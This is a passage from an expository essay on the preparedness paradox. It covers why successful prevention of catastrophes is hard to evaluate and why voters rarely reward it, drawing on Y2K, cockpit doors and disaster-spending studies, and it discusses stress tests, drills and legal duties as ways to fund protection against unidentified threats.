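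The BEA did not recommend redesigning the doors. It considered attacks from the cabin the greater danger, and the designs it examined for letting the captain back in would have either weakened security or added cost for little benefit. European regulators recommended keeping two people in the cockpit at all times. This probably makes such a crash less likely, but pilots have deliberately crashed planes with a colleague beside them.

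Investigators could trace the deaths on the Germanwings flight minute by minute, but nobody can identify anyone the doors have saved. On Stewart and Mueller's assumptions, the doors would have saved about 600 lives in the United States between 2003 and 2015. Assuming one attack a century lowers that figure to 60, fewer than died on the Germanwings flight. The comparison is rough because it sets American lives saved against deaths in a European crash. But even with hindsight, judging whether the doors have prevented more deaths than they have caused requires assuming how many attacks there would have been without them.

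### What fifty quiet years can show

Suppose a country faces a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and adopts a policy that may halve it to 0.5%. Fifty years then pass without a catastrophe. The chance of this was 0.99^50, or about 60.5%, if the policy did nothing, and 0.995^50, or about 77.8%, if it worked. The outcome was therefore about 1.29 times as likely if the policy worked, so someone who initially gave the policy a 50% chance of working should now raise that to about 56%.

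Fifty quiet years would raise people's belief that the policy worked from 50% to only 62%, even if a working policy would remove the risk completely. To become 95% confident that it had halved the risk, from 1% to 0.5% a year, they would need about 585 quiet years in a row. Even at the lower risk, there is only about a 5% chance of a run that long.

A policy that works can also look like a failure. Even if the policy halved the risk, there is a 22% chance of at least one catastrophe in fifty years. If exactly one happened, someone who had been 50% confident that the policy worked should lower their confidence to about 39%, and voters would probably lose more confidence than that.

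The policy can still be a good investment. If the catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage, cutting its yearly risk by half a percentage point is worth $50 billion a year on average.

A policy is much easier to evaluate when there are many separate cases to compare. If fifty countries adopted it, fifty similar countries did not, and each faced its own independent risk, the expected totals over fifty years would be about 12 catastrophes in the first group and 25 in the second. Researchers can study seat belts this way because there are millions of drivers, but they can't make the same comparison for global catastrophes because there is only one world to observe.

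An unidentified threat is harder still because nobody knows the starting risk. Suppose it is equally likely to have been 1% or 0.01% a year, and the policy is equally likely to have halved it or done nothing. This gives four possibilities, each with a 25% chance at the start:

| Yearly risk before the policy | Did the policy halve it? | Chance of fifty quiet years | Belief after fifty quiet years |
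|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Yes | 77.8% | 23.1% |
| 1% | No | 60.5% | 17.9% |
| 0.01% | Yes | 99.8% | 29.5% |
| 0.01% | No | 99.5% | 29.5% |

Belief in the policy, the sum of the two "yes" rows, has risen from 50% to only about 53%, while belief that the danger was small all along has risen from 50% to 59%. The quiet years are better evidence that the danger was small than that the policy worked.

When people have identified a threat, they can look for other evidence. Engineers can hit a cockpit door to see how much force it withstands, and security services can count attempted hijackings. But nobody can count near misses from a threat that nobody has thought of. Governments can still test general protections in drills, such as by timing food deliveries from a reserve, although a drill doesn't show whether anyone will need the food.

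### The preparedness paradox

It is reasonable to become slightly less worried after a long quiet period. But limited harm doesn't prove that preparation was unnecessary, and the mistake of thinking it does is called the preparedness paradox. The more effective the preparation was, the less we can learn from the quiet about the original danger. If a policy removed the risk completely, fifty quiet years would follow whether the original risk was large or small.

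Governments phased out CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, and cut the pollution that causes acid rain. In 2022 the American commentator Matt Walsh pointed out that people no longer talked about the ozone hole or acid rain, and suggested that they had never been anything to worry about.

People also pay less attention to risks during quiet periods. According to *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, warnings have less effect on people who have already taken a risk many times without harm. After a disaster, people may instead overreact. The research review *High impact low probability events* describes how vivid images lead them to overestimate the chance of a repeat.

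Successful protection can even make a later disaster worse. When a levee keeps a river out for decades, people come to believe the land behind it is safe, and they build houses there. When a flood does come over the top, it reaches more people than it would have without the levee.

### The Year 2000 problem

The most disputed example of the preparedness paradox is the Year 2000 problem. To save memory, programmers often stored years as two digits, so 1999 was "99". They realised that computers might read "00" as 1900 and miscalculate anything that depended on dates, such as interest payments or maintenance schedules. Estimates of global spending on repairs range from about $300 billion to $600 billion, and the United States alone spent about $100 billion.

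Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The Pentagon lost the use of data from some spy satellites for several hours, and some monitoring equipment failed at Japanese nuclear power stations without endangering anyone. One of the worst failures went unnoticed until May. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, had miscalculated pregnant women's ages and given more than 150 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

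Italy, Russia and South Korea had prepared much less than the United States or Britain, and they fared about as well. Many small businesses had waited to see what would break. In the autumn of 1999 fewer than a third of American school districts had finished repairing their essential systems, but schools also had few problems. Sceptics also point out that many organisations had started their 2000 financial year during 1999, so a serious fault should have caused widespread trouble before January. They conclude that most organisations could have fixed systems as they failed, at much lower cost.

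Defenders of the spending reply that the countries that did little were not a fair comparison, because they benefited from repairs that American software companies had made for customers everywhere, and many relied less on old computer systems. Countries that started late could also learn from others which systems needed attention. A school with a broken payroll program can write cheques by hand for a week, but a large bank that miscalculates millions of accounts cannot easily correct them by hand.

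Both sides could be partly right, because the total bill covers very different jobs. Repairing the main systems of banks and telephone companies was probably worth the money, since programmers found real faults in them. The sceptics have better evidence about smaller organisations, where much of the checking was probably unnecessary. But no large bank ran on unrepaired software, so nobody could observe what would have happened without the repairs.

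This case was unusually easy to judge because everyone knew the problem's cause and exact date, and countries had prepared to very different degrees. If analysts still disagree about it, they are unlikely to agree on whether a refuge or a grain reserve has been worth its cost when nobody has needed it for fifty years.

### The cost of giving a warning

Somebody usually has to recommend a precaution before anyone pays for it, and that person will probably look wrong. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies, with 5,342 participants in total, that tested whether this makes people reluctant to warn about unlikely disasters.

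In the first study, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts on biological risks who believed there was a 5% chance that an extremely dangerous new virus would emerge within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. Without the vaccine, the virus would kill millions of people, but if it never emerged, the money would be wasted. The researchers told all participants that decision-makers would take the warning seriously, but told half that their warning would be public and the other half that they would remain anonymous.

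Participants rated how likely they were to warn on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.56 in the public group and 5.25 in the anonymous group. Concern about blame averaged 4.12 in the public group and 2.90 in the anonymous group. Fear of blame therefore seems to discourage some warnings, although even the public group was slightly more inclined to warn than not. The situation was also imaginary, and real experts have more to lose.

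The vaccine would be a bargain. If the virus would kill two million people, a 5% chance of it amounts to 100,000 expected deaths, so a $10 billion vaccine would cost $100,000 per life saved, an eighth of Stewart and Mueller's figure for cockpit doors. But 19 times out of 20 the virus would not emerge, and the expert would seem to have wasted the money.

Another study tested whether people worry more about warning of unlikely risks than of likely ones. Each of the 539 participants imagined one of two storms. One storm was 99% likely to cause a million deaths, while the other had only a 1% chance of causing 100 million, so the expected number of deaths was nearly the same. Participants were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to stay anonymous when the chance was 1% (3.67 against 3.24). The difference is modest, but Caviola and colleagues found a similar pattern among Chinese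 participants, elected officials in American local government, and AI researchers.

The fear of blame is realistic. Participants judged a warning less justified if the disaster then did not happen, and so did a sample of judges and lawyers, whose job includes judging decisions fairly. People were also more reluctant to warn if nobody else had done so or if there was little objective evidence of the danger. Someone who recommends preparing for a threat that nobody has identified is likely to face both conditions. It helped to say clearly that the risk was unlikely but still worth addressing.

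In *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, 24 field epidemiologists, or 42.9% of those surveyed, said that fear of punishment or blame had a high impact on whether people reported outbreaks. The sample was small, and the survey concerned outbreaks that had already begun. Officials may be even less willing to warn of an outbreak that might never happen.

One remedy is to judge warners by many predictions instead of one. The blog post *how much should the ideal person* suggests collecting and scoring their track records. If someone gives a hundred separate warnings of 5% risks and about five of the disasters happen, that person was right about the risks even though about 95 of the disasters never happened. This works for storms or disease outbreaks, but nobody can build a track record of predicting human extinction.

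### When nobody is left to learn

Before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, began operating in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists had concluded that there was no significant risk. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article, argues that a physicist with private doubts had little to gain by voicing them. The physicist would be ridiculed if nothing happened, and would have little time or reason to enjoy being proved right if the world ended.

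Extinction also removes the evidence that neglecting a threat was a mistake. Taleb makes a similar point about books on how millionaires got rich. The writers interview successful people who took risks and conclude that taking risks leads to wealth, but they leave out the "cemetery", his term for everyone who took the same risks and went bankrupt.

Suppose 1,000 worlds each neglect a 0.5% yearly risk of extinction for a century. About 606 of them survive, because 0.995^100 is about 0.606. Historians in all 606 can truthfully write that neglect did no harm. If they started out thinking that this risk and no risk at all were equally likely, a century of survival should raise their belief in "no risk" to about 62%. They would have reasoned correctly from their evidence, but they would all lean towards the wrong answer, and the other 394 worlds would have no historians to correct them. If people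 could have recovered from the disaster, historians in those 394 worlds would have recorded it.

Humanity's 2,000 centuries of survival are evidence that natural risks are low. Some people argue that survival is no evidence of safety, since nobody could ever observe the opposite, but an example from the philosopher John Leslie shows why this goes too far. He imagined a prisoner who survives because every member of a firing squad misses. The prisoner couldn't have observed being dead, but should still suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. We have no such survival record for new dangers, and as *Big bang, low bar* points out, we can't learn about novel risks by trial and error.

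### Losing the small warnings

Smaller disasters leave survivors who can learn from them. Preventing these disasters may therefore make a large one more likely, because it removes the warnings that would have led people to prepare. In 2020, the blogger stecas argued that some "endurable" disasters may do more good than harm for this reason. After September 11, for example, governments tightened airline security, and no attack of the same kind has succeeded since.

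In a simple model of the argument, endurable and terminal disasters arrive at random. Terminal disasters end civilisation. Endurable ones vary randomly in severity, and those that are severe enough (about 37%) lead people to take precautions that slightly reduce the rate of both kinds. In the simulations, civilisations where endurable disasters were initially more frequent lasted longer on average.

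The model practically guarantees this result because its endurable disasters can only reduce the risk of terminal ones. In reality, endurable disasters can also increase that risk. One commenter pointed out that a catastrophe weakens humanity's ability to deal with the next one, and stecas agreed, adding that the First World War helped cause the Second. Another commenter worried that Covid-19 would lead more scientists to experiment with dangerous germs, some of which could escape from laboratories.

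stecas did not propose causing disasters, but did suggest that working to prevent pandemic flu, among other threats, might be counterproductive. That would mean accepting a large number of certain deaths for an uncertain benefit. There are less terrible ways to learn. Governments can hold exercises, study near misses, or listen to experts who already understand the danger. These may persuade fewer people than a real disaster would, but they don't kill anyone.

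Disasters are also less useful as warnings about unidentified threats, because people tend to prepare for the kind of disaster they have just had. September 11 led to stronger cockpit doors, which don't protect anyone from a virus. Even that preparation may not last. Covid-19 killed millions of people, but by 2026 many countries' health and research budgets were shrinking again.

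## Whether voters reward prevention

Taleb imagines a legislator who loses his seat after requiring the cockpit doors that would have prevented the September 11 attacks. Political scientists can use records of votes and government spending to check whether real voters also fail to reward prevention. If so, politicians who want to be re-elected have little reason to fund it, and the fourth premise is in doubt for any democracy.

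### Votes in American counties

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra compared federal disaster spending with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in nearly all of the 3,141 US counties. They sorted federal programmes into relief and preparedness. Relief included payments to farmers who had lost crops, grants to families and money for clearing debris. Preparedness included flood control, training for firefighters, and planning for earthquakes and hurricanes.

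For each county, they added up the spending per person in the three years before each election, then estimated how the vote for the president's party changed with each kind of spending. They controlled for disaster damage, the party's previous result in the county, lasting differences between counties, and anything that affected the whole country in a given year. The table converts their main estimates into the effect of raising spending from $1 to $10 per person.

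| Kind of spending | Change in vote share for the president's party | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| All relief | +0.77 percentage points | Yes |
| Relief paid directly to individuals | +0.88 | Yes |
| Relief for whole communities | −0.09 | No |
| All preparedness | −0.23 | No |

At these rates, the party gains about one extra vote for every $27,000 spent on relief, but no detectable votes from spending on preparedness. Even at the favourable end of the 95% margin of error, raising preparedness spending from $1 to $10 per person would gain the party only about 0.12 points, so the study did not miss a large reward.

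Voters rewarded relief spending only when the government paid it directly to individuals, so they may have been rewarding the money rather than the relief. Healy and Malhotra could not usefully test whether the same was true of preparedness spending, because only 0.4% of it went to individuals.

Healy and Malhotra also tested other explanations. Voters did not reward projects even when they began and ended within one presidential term, which counts against the idea that voters fail to reward a levee because a later president finishes it. Larger projects did no better than small ones. Relief spending in the year before the election had about the same effect as relief over three years, so voters were not responding only to recent spending. Healy and Malhotra still call voters myopic, meaning that voters are unwilling to pay before a disaster happens.

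Federal spending fits these incentives. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of about 16 to 1. Counties that had supported the president's party received more relief than others, but not noticeably more preparedness spending.

### How $1 of preparedness saves $15

To estimate what preparedness is worth, Healy and Malhotra compared each county's disaster damage with its preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles. They found that 1% more spending was associated with about 0.105% less damage. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, counting only the three years before each election, so a 0.105% reduction is about $49.4 million. Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so a 1% increase is $6.7 million. Dividing the reduction by the increase gives a saving of $7.37 per dollar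 of preparedness spending in a single cycle.

Many preparedness projects last longer than that. Healy and Malhotra assumed that the protection wears out at 6% a year and that money loses 4% of its value for each year of delay. Together these mean dividing the saving by about 1.48 for every four years from one election to the next, and the total over all future cycles is

7.37/1.48 + 7.37/1.48² + 7.37/1.48³ + … = 7.37/0.48 ≈ $15

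This number is imprecise. The statistical error in the 0.105% estimate alone gives a 95% range of roughly $3 to $27 saved per $1 spent. The number is also an average for projects the government funded, and if officials chose the most urgent ones, the next project would save less. But preparedness would still be a good investment at $3. On the central estimate, spending an extra $1 per American before the 2000 election would have cost about $291 million and brought a net gain of about $4 billion.

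### What county results cannot show

Because Healy and Malhotra had data on votes but not on news coverage, they could not distinguish voters who would gladly reward a levee but had never heard of it from voters who didn't care. Voters could easily have overlooked the government's spending on preparedness, which was only $1.59 per person over three years before the 2000 election.

Preparedness spending was not assigned at random. The comparison controls for lasting differences between counties, but something else might have changed a county's politics just as its spending rose. The study also covers only federal spending, and its main results cover only presidential elections. A preliminary analysis of Senate elections again found almost no effect, but the estimates were too imprecise to be conclusive.

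Evidence from one federal programme suggests that publicity may matter. In the late 1990s, Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for preparedness and involved local businesses and community leaders. The change in the Democratic vote between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9% more favourable to the Democrats in those communities than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra could not rule out other causes, but voters there would have had a chance to hear about the work. The next administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, the same day an earthquake struck the Seattle area, where people credited the programme with limiting the damage.

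### Why a reasonable voter might punish prevention

*Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) offers an explanation that does not require voters to be short-sighted or uninformed about spending. In its mathematical model, voters see what a politician spends on prevention and relief, and whether a disaster happens. But the politician knows more than they do about whether the prevention is needed. Voters also can't tell whether the politician is honest or corrupt, and a corrupt one can profit from unnecessary projects.

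In a simplified example with invented numbers, 20 of 100 towns have corrupt mayors, and 30% of towns need a levee, whether the mayor is honest or corrupt. Honest mayors build a levee only if the town needs one, so 24 of the 80 honest mayors build. All 20 corrupt mayors build, because they take a share of the money. A voter who sees a levee going up should therefore put the chance that the mayor is corrupt at 20 in 44, or about 45%. A challenger has only a 20% chance of being corrupt, so a voter who wants honest government has a good reason to choose the challenger, even though there is a 68% chance that the town needs the levee.

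An honest mayor who expects this has a reason not to build, even when the river is dangerous. A corrupt mayor may also hold back, if keeping the job is worth more than stealing from one project. When no mayor builds, voters have no evidence against their own mayor, so they re-elect him or her. Voters know that mayors in general spend too little on prevention, but no mayor wants to be the first to spend more, because doing so would look suspicious.

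Relief does not have this problem. Everyone can see a flooded town, and both honest and corrupt mayors will send help, so helping is no sign of corruption. Voters can also see whether the help arrived. They could therefore reward relief and punish prevention while caring only about being well governed.

If Gailmard and Patty are right, telling voters that preparedness saves $15 for every $1 spent will not do much to make them reward it. Voters can accept that figure and still suspect that a particular levee is a waste of money. They need some way to check the project, or rules that stop politicians from profiting from it.

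An experiment in *Who Do You Trust?* supports part of this account. Players could contribute money to prevent a simulated disaster. A leader who knew the true cost reported it to them and could exaggerate it. When the rules let the leader benefit from excess contributions, players trusted the leader less and gave less. This was a sensible response to the leader's incentives, but such incentives are much harder to see in politics than in a game with explicit rules.

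People may also doubt that prevention will work, even if they trust the politician. For *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, Hartmann (2023) surveyed 810 people in 36 villages in southern Malawi, where floods are common. Each person chose six times between two imaginary candidates for parliament who had handled a recent flood differently. Respondents gave candidates more credit for working on relief than for working on a preparedness plan. But when told that the plan had limited the damage, they valued it about as much as a donation to the village. Hartmann concludes that voters value preparedness but expect it to fail.

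Hartmann found no sign that fear of corruption explained this. But respondents already knew whether each candidate had been convicted of corruption, so they had little need to infer corruption from the candidate's spending. The result is therefore only weak evidence against Gailmard and Patty's argument.

### Disasters too rare to affect a career

Fox and Van Weelden present a second model in *Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst*. In this model, voters don't see an official's ability or the precautions the official takes. They judge ability by results and then decide whether to keep the official. When a crisis is rare enough, an official who cares about keeping the job neglects prevention and works on other things that benefit voters, even if the crisis would be catastrophic.

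Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening during an official's term and would certainly lead voters to dismiss the official. Precautions that halve that risk would raise the official's chance of staying in office by at most half a percentage point. If the same effort spent on bus services would add two points, an ambitious official will improve the buses. This holds whether the disaster would kill a hundred people or a million, because the worst voters can do is dismiss the official.

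Publicity should help if voters don't reward precautions because they can't see them, as Fox and Van Weelden assume. But in Gailmard and Patty's model, voters already see the spending and hold it against the politician, so publicity without proof that the project is needed could make the problem worse.

Both models also weaken the case for calling voters myopic, because sensible voters could produce the pattern that Healy and Malhotra found. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels found that voters punish incumbents for droughts and floods, and took this as evidence of poor judgement, since no politician controls the weather. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023) similarly argues that a flood lets voters see how well the incumbent copes with one, so it can change votes even if nobody blames the incumbent for the rain. Voting patterns alone cannot show whether voters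 are short-sighted, and several researchers have asked voters directly.

### What people want when someone asks them

Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness, which Bechtel and Mannino stress is less than half. But they also report that the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010, so preparedness got about 3% of the total. By that standard, the public wanted much more prevention than it was getting. Some respondents may have split the money almost evenly because they had no strong view, so the exact figure matters less than the large gap between it and actual spending.

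Telling respondents about the benefits of preparedness increased the amount they gave it only slightly. Those who read that more preparedness could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion gave it about $5 million more than those who had not, who gave an average of $44 million.

Respondents also considered a dam that would save $20 million in a flood. Average support, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 6.3 when the dam cost $14 million and 6.8 when it cost $2 million. Having lived through a disaster made no consistent difference to either answer, whether Bechtel and Mannino used people's own accounts or county damage records. The most patient respondents gave about two percentage points more of the budget to preparedness than the least patient, and their support for the dam was more than half a point higher. This is some evidence of short-sightedness, but the effect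 is far too small to explain a ratio of thirty to one.

Politicians appear to misjudge these preferences. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, 2022) reports surveys of state legislators and members of the public across the United States. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief. After learning what their state spent, respondents on average wanted it to spend about six times as much on each. But legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief, and they were more willing to spend on relief themselves.

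Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) present the largest challenge to the idea of voter myopia in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, published in the *Journal of Politics* in April 2026. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% said the government should prioritize prevention over relief, and 20% said the reverse. Most Republicans and most people with little trust in government also put prevention first.

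Gilens and colleagues checked in several ways whether people's support for prevention was sincere. Before mentioning either policy, they asked respondents what came to mind about disaster spending, and 30% brought up prevention while 33% brought up relief. They also showed people arguments for one or both policies. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for putting prevention first averaged 0.80 among people who read only the arguments for it and 0.72 among those who also read the arguments for relief. The matching figures for putting relief first were 0.61 and 0.55.

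Respondents then rated imaginary governors running for re-election. Some governors had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention or relief, while others had refused. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. It raised the share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief.

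This is almost the opposite of what Healy and Malhotra found in real elections. One possible reason is that Covid-19 was a major concern in 2021. By 2023, support for more prevention spending had fallen by 6.6 points, about twice as much as support for relief, but people still clearly put prevention first. Gilens and colleagues used online samples matched to the population on certain characteristics rather than random samples. This could have shifted the percentages somewhat, but it is unlikely to have turned a minority into a 69% majority.

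People may also favour prevention in a survey because it sounds responsible. Gilens and colleagues therefore looked for state ballot measures, on which voters decide a policy directly. They found 12 between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. State legislatures had put 11 of them to voters at general elections, and voters approved nine (82%), compared with 75% of all measures put to voters this way over a similar period. One fewer approval would have brought the rate down to 73%, so the results show that prevention is about as popular as other things legislatures ask voters to approve, but not that it is more popular. Legislatures may also avoid holding votes they expect to lose.

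In 2006, 64% of California voters approved Proposition 1E, which let the state borrow $4.1 billion for flood control, mostly in the Central Valley. In a poll about two weeks earlier, just under 60% of those with an opinion had said they would vote for it. Healy and Malhotra note that it won 67% in Los Angeles County, even though most of the spending would not directly protect the county.

### Why support does not turn into votes

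The simplest explanation for the difference between the surveys and the elections is that voters rarely hear what a politician has done about prevention. Gilens and colleagues told respondents whether each governor had increased spending on prevention. Real voters have to find this out, and journalists are much more likely to report on a president handing out aid after a hurricane than on a drainage project in a dry year. A ballot measure avoids this problem because voters see the proposal when they vote.

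Politicians' mistaken beliefs about voters can keep the problem going. A legislator who thinks voters care only about relief has no reason to advertise a new levee. Voters then don't hear about the levee and don't reward the legislator for it, which the legislator takes as proof that they don't care about prevention.

News coverage may weaken this cycle. In an experiment reported in *Local News and the Electoral Incentive to Invest in Infrastructure*, telling American city and county politicians about news coverage of infrastructure failures made those in competitive seats more willing to support a costly investment. The result fits the idea that politicians will pay for maintenance when they expect voters to learn why it was necessary, but it does not show that voters rewarded them.

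Lack of information is probably not the whole explanation. In *Public Attribution of Responsibility for Disaster Preparedness across Three Levels of Government*, Wehde and Nowlin surveyed residents of the South Atlantic and Gulf coasts of the United States, who assigned governments only limited responsibility for hurricane preparedness. People who think households should prepare themselves may not give a president much credit for helping. Voters also consider parties, taxes, wars and many other issues, so someone can prefer prevention to relief and still vote for the same party as last time.

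Nicholas Short, who co-wrote the 2026 article, said in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) that politicians are wrong to expect voters to punish such spending. He thought a backlash unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, both parties support it, and officials explain why it is needed. These conditions are sensible, but in Gailmard and Patty's model, voters punish prevention because they can't tell whether it is wasteful. Support from both parties might reassure them, since the opposition normally has a reason to expose a useless project.

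Prevention is easiest to explain just after a disaster, but it can also be harder to fund then. Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026), in *Focusing Attention, Defocusing Policy*, use a mathematical model to show how a climate disaster can make voters more worried about future risks while leaving less money to reduce them. The disaster destroys part of the economy's output, and rebuilding uses up public funds.

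Public attention may not last either. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding the city. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters ranked hurricane protection as their top concern. The difference between the questions explains part of the drop, but probably not most of it.

### Disasters that voters can picture

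All of this evidence concerns disasters that people already know about. The closest anyone has come to asking about unidentified threats is Gilens and colleagues' question about disasters in general. But when respondents wrote down what came to mind, 47% mentioned natural disasters and 44% mentioned public health disasters, so the prevention they supported was of familiar disasters such as floods and epidemics.

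Bechtel and Mannino could tell people what the dam would cost, how often the river flooded and how much damage the dam would prevent. California's campaigners could point to New Orleans. A politician who proposes a refuge against unidentified threats can tell voters the cost but not the danger or the benefit. Both models suggest that voters would be less willing to support a refuge than a levee, because they would be even less able to check whether it was needed, and the disaster would probably not come while the politician was in office.

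Some general protections could win votes because they also help against familiar threats. A government can defend a grain reserve by citing bad harvests, or sewage monitoring by citing influenza, without mentioning unknown dangers. This approach is much less useful for a refuge that only matters if nearly everyone else has died.

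## Ways to make institutions pay for protection against the unknown

Elected politicians could pay for prevention, and regulators, insurers, donors and users of a service also spend money on it for their own reasons. Those reasons help against unforeseeable catastrophes only if someone can check what the money bought and the reasons still apply when nobody can name the threat.

In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the economist and serving Australian minister Andrew Leigh argued that few people pay to prevent extinction because anyone who makes it less likely receives only a small part of the benefit. Other countries share the benefit without paying, and so do future people, who can't vote, buy insurance or sue. Leigh also said that companies earn more from powerful new technology than from making it safe, that successful prevention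 is hard to see, and that some of the gravest dangers may be ones nobody has identified.

Leigh wants governments to ask how a new technology changes the risk of extinction, as well as how it affects jobs and growth. Nobody can answer that for a danger they haven't thought of. His idea of "survival capital" is more useful here. It covers institutions, monitoring systems, spare capacity and international arrangements that make an irreversible collapse less likely, and he thinks societies should invest in them as they do in other kinds of capital. Officials can inspect much of this without knowing what the threat will be. Leigh's lecture shows that a minister is willing to raise the subject, but he announced no spending.

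### Paying for tested capability

A government can pay a manager for the ability to cope with a catastrophe, though not for each catastrophe that doesn't happen. Taxpayers would fund the protection, and the manager's budget would depend on how well the protection performed in tests. For a food reserve, inspectors could measure how long it takes to feed a city after normal supplies stop. The test specifies the damage but not the cause, so it is relevant to a war, a crop disease or something nobody has described.

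Tests also produce evidence much faster than waiting for a disaster. Suppose a well-run reserve passes an unannounced drill 90% of the time and a badly run one passes 50% of the time. The well-run reserve is 1.8^10, or about 357, times as likely to pass ten drills in a row. After ten straight passes, someone who began 50% confident that the reserve was well run should be about 99.7% confident. In the earlier example, fifty years without a catastrophe raised confidence in a policy from 50% to only about 56%.

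Netflix applied the same idea to its computers. Its engineers wrote Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down working servers at random, so programmers have to build services that keep running when a server fails, whatever the cause. Hospitals similarly cut their mains supply to check that the generators start.

Bank regulators have the most experience of basing financial requirements on test results. In 2009 American officials estimated how much the 19 largest US banking companies would lose in a severe recession, then told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion in capital. But a scenario-based test covers only what its designers thought of. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed a European stress test in July 2011 and needed a government rescue three months later. Dexia held a great deal of government debt, and the test scenario did not include a default by any euro-area country.

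Some regulators therefore also require a "reverse" stress test, in which a bank assumes it has failed and works backwards to possible causes. This test is better suited to unknown threats because it starts from the damage, but staff still have to imagine the causes.

Somebody also needs a reason to fix the faults that a test reveals. In July 2004 American emergency planners rehearsed a fictional storm, Hurricane Pam, that flooded New Orleans. They had not finished the resulting plans when Katrina hit 13 months later. In 2016 British officials rehearsed an influenza pandemic and concluded that the country could not cope with a severe one, but the government had not fully carried out many of their recommendations when Covid-19 appeared. The American bank test worked better because banks that fell short had to raise the missing capital.

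Managers can prepare for the test instead of the disaster. If they know the date of a drill, they can borrow lorries for the day. Unannounced drills make this harder, especially if the people who run them don't report to the manager.

### Legal duties to assess catastrophic risk

A government can order its officials to look for catastrophic risks. This costs taxpayers little, since it mostly takes analysts' time, but it is easier to check that the analysts wrote a report than that they searched well.

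In the United States, much of the debate concerns Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance to federal agencies on weighing the costs and benefits of regulations. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, complained that agencies often ignore small chances of disaster, and that the Supreme Court has sometimes let them round such chances down to zero. A proposed amendment to the circular would have agencies calculate the costs and benefits of measures against catastrophes but also justify the measures in words, because multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss gives an unreliable answer. A separate executive order would require each relevant agency to submit a yearly plan with experts' estimates of the dangers and proposals for reducing them.

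Phillips-Robins rejects the idea that some dangers are too uncertain to be assigned probabilities. People who go to a café during a pandemic act as if they had estimated the danger, even if they would refuse to name a number, and regulators have to do the same. This argument is persuasive for dangers that somebody has raised. But the conservationist whose table had no column for moths eating native plants omitted that outcome because she had never considered it, not because she judged it improbable. A yearly plan would have left it out for the same reason.

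Phillips-Robins reports that an executive order already requires agencies to hold annual meetings about their priorities, but that these meetings have become routine and have little practical effect.

In April 2023, the budget office published a draft revision of Circular A-4 with a footnote encouraging analysts to consider whether a regulation involving catastrophic risk might impose costs on future generations. In *LawAI’s thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023) welcomed the footnote but wanted firmer rules. They suggested setting a minimum period for every analysis to cover and stating clearly that even very improbable catastrophes count.

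The budget office issued the final version of the revised Circular A-4 on 9 November 2023 and applied it to newly proposed rules from 1 March 2024, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025). In February 2025, under a new president, the office withdrew the revision and restored the 2003 version.

The change matters most for benefits in the distant future. The 2023 version had a default discount rate of 2% a year. At a constant 2%, preventing $1 billion of damage a century from now is worth about $138 million today. The 2003 version normally uses 3% and 7%, which reduce the same benefit to about $52 million and $1.2 million.

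Britain's equivalent guide, the Treasury's Green Book, includes an allowance for catastrophe in its discount rate. Winter and colleagues approve, because this at least takes the risk into account. But the allowance makes all future benefits count for less. If officials allow 1% a year for an event that would wipe out the returns from every project, a benefit a century away loses about 63% of its value. A policy gets no credit in the discount rate for making the event less likely. The 2022 edition mentions "unforeseeable occurrences" among the risks behind the allowance, so British officials treat the unforeseeable as a reason to give the future less weight.

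In 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report on catastrophic and existential risks. A president can't simply withdraw the Act the way the budget office withdrew its circular. In 2024 RAND, a research organisation, published an assessment for this purpose that covered asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and AI, all of which are known unknowns. The assessment may help governments prepare for these risks, but it doesn't show that a duty to report will uncover new ones.

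In *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance*, Boyd and Wilson (2025) want New Zealand to take global catastrophes more seriously. In August 2025, its government published a draft briefing on long-term hazards. Boyd and Wilson praise the briefing for favouring prevention over emergency response, but criticise it for concentrating on familiar local hazards and leaving out war and most other global catastrophes. These are left out partly because a nuclear war on the other side of the world doesn't clearly fall within the remit of agencies built to manage local natural disasters. Yet such a war could cut off New Zealand's trade, leaving farmers without imported fuel just as a colder climate reduced their harvests.

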